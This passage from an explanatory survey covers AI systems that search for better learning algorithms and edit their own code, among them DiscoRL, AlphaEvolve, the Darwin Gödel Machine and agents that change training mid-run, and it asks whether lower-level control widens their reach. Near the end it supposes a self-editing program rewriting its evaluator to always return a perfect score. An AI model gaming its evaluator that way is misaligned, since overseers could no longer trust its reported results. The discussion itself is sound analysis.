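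DiscoRL starts with a random meta-network and shares it among a large population of agents, each in its own environment. A version called Disco57 learned its rule on 57 Atari games. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports a score of 13.86 for Disco57, higher than the hand-designed rules tested on these games. The score is an average over the middle half of the results, on a scale where 1 normally means human performance.

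Disco57 had learned its rule on those same games, so its performance elsewhere is better evidence that the rule is general. Oh and colleagues report that it also worked well in environments with very different observations and actions. Disco103, which learned from two more collections of environments, performed even better. The predictions that were given no meaning in advance came to track two useful quantities, upcoming large rewards and how varied the agent's future actions would be.

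People still chose the environments and their rewards, the designs of the agents and the meta-network, and the information the rule receives. They also supplied gradient descent, which trains the meta-network.

### Language models that edit code

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses language models instead of random mutations. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), the user describes the problem and supplies a starting program, often a naive solution. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) adds that the user typically also provides the evaluator, the program that scores candidates. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

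1. It puts some of the better programs so far into a prompt.
2. Gemini models propose changes to the code.
3. The evaluator runs the new programs and scores them.
4. A database stores the results and selects programs for later prompts.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* paper (2025) reports that the system found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method of 1969. The algorithm is new, but it can be written in ordinary arithmetic.

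AlphaEvolve also sped up a matrix calculation used to train Gemini by 23 per cent, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. The calculation must have taken up only about 5 per cent of the training time, so speeding it up could not have saved more than that. Since Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's proposals, this is a self-improving loop, though a slow one. If each round saved 1 per cent, it would take 69 rounds to halve the training time.

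The gain can be larger where people have done less optimization. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the payments company Klarna used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers while improving the model's quality. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes how AlphaEvolve also found new learning rules for games with hidden information.

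Unlike AlphaEvolve, which edits a program the user gives it, the Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own code. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested each change on programming tasks instead.

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one agent, a Python program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. The agent analyzes records of its attempts at tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. If the new version can still edit code, it joins an archive of possible parents. Unlike EURISKO, which ran into bugs whenever it edited its control procedures, the Darwin Gödel Machine can discard a broken version and continue from another in the archive.

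Over 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench, which tests changes to real software projects, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The useful changes included more precise editing tools and a procedure that makes several attempts and picks the best. Progress tapered off quickly when the original agent made all the changes, so better agents seem to be better at improving agents. But some of the gain may come from extra computation, as it did for LEGO-Prover.

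The search also selected agents partly by luck. Success rose from 14 to 38 per cent on 50 tasks from another benchmark, Polyglot, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, which its search had not used. This is good evidence of general improvement, although the agent evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20 to 24.5 per cent.

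The Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't change its language model, its benchmarks, or the rules for keeping agents and choosing parents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two related systems, the earlier Gödel Agent and the newer Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

### Changing a network during training

By late 2026, agents could also edit the parts of training that the Darwin Gödel Machine left unchanged. In *Reactive Optimizers* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2026), an agent rewrites the optimizer, the code that computes changes to the weights, while a network trains. On image and language tasks for which nobody had tuned an optimizer, this method matched or beat the best standard choice. The result doesn't show that it would beat careful tuning by an expert.

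doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) goes further. Its agent can change the data, objective, optimizer and architecture in the middle of training. The agent looks for things the network fails to learn, writes small programs to handle them, and inserts these into the network as "code layers". Ordinary training then adjusts how much the network relies on each one.

In one test, a transformer learned classical algorithms on inputs of certain sizes but did badly on sizes in between. Adding code layers raised its accuracy on those sizes from 33 to 79 per cent. Training the original network for twice as long didn't solve the problem. The agent's training data probably included descriptions of these algorithms, so it may have transferred known procedures rather than discovered new ones.

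In another test, the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash served as both the agent and the model the agent worked on. Its accuracy on two mathematics competitions rose from 64 to 71 per cent when it had a code layer that reads its internal activity. Such competitions have few problems, so the gain amounts to only a handful of extra correct answers.

The effect on the strongest commercial models is harder to measure. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's progress. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) explains that AI systems help researchers design architectures, adjust settings, generate training data and find bugs. Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, but we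 can't tell from that pace how much of the improvement came from AI-designed parts.

Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* gives a clearer comparison with people. In this contest, 18 language models made 153 autonomous attempts to improve the optimizer for a small model. The best attempt, by Anthropic's Fable 5, closed 81.7 per cent of the gap to the human record.

### Does a lower level set a weaker limit?

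Each system lets a search change part of the old fixed vocabulary, but relies on a new fixed vocabulary to do so.

| System | What it can change | What it can't change |
|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero | The learning algorithm | Its 65 operations, the three-part structure and the test tasks |
| DiscoRL | The learning rule | The design of the agents and meta-network, and the rewards |
| AlphaEvolve | The user's program | The Gemini models and, usually, the evaluator |
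| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own Python code | Its language model, benchmarks and selection rules |
| doubleAI's agent | Data, objective, optimizer and architecture | The goal and rules that people set |

The regress can continue down to the hardware. OpenAI has used its models to optimize circuits in its Jalapeño chip, which runs AI models. Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) describes a processor for which AI systems designed even the instruction set, the basic operations available to software. It reports that the processor delivers 4.59 times the performance per watt of a modern conventional one. But people chose the 25 programs used to judge it (TechSpot, *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient*, 2026).

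Moving down a level can widen the span, but only until the language can express every computation. Python already can, so rewriting the Darwin Gödel Machine in machine code wouldn't let it express any new algorithms. Changing a transformer's architecture can still widen the span, because a single pass can express only some computations. For example, a code layer with a loop that runs longer on longer inputs could follow any number of card rotations in one pass.

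Descriptions usually get longer when the primitives are lower-level. AutoML-Zero needs 14 instructions for a small network that a programmer could build and train with a few calls to a standard library. A system can recover most of the difference by building its own library, as in the invariance theorem, but AutoML-Zero cannot name and reuse code.

Longer descriptions also reduce how much a search can reach unless something else guides it. In AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model trained on human code guides the search. This fits Silva's result that shortening a search requires knowledge about the answer. These systems can write any Python program, but in practice they try the changes their language models tend to suggest.

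Zhang and colleagues took the agent that had evolved on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and replaced the model with other language models, without further evolution. The experiment shows how much the frozen model and the editable code each contribute.

| Language model | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The two models did about equally well with the original code. The evolved code helped both, but it helped Claude four times as much as the other model. A system that can edit only its code may therefore find a good design and still benefit little from it until someone supplies a better model.

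Even as a system gains control over lower levels, some part of its evaluation must stay fixed. If a program could edit its own evaluator, the easiest way to get a perfect score would be to make the evaluator always return one. Designers could require each new evaluator to pass another test, but that test would then be fixed. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the tasks change along with the agent, which would free it from a single benchmark but still require some way to decide which tasks are worth adding.

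Choosing a good evaluator is also a large part of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions. Some of these became clear only after the experts saw the first results.
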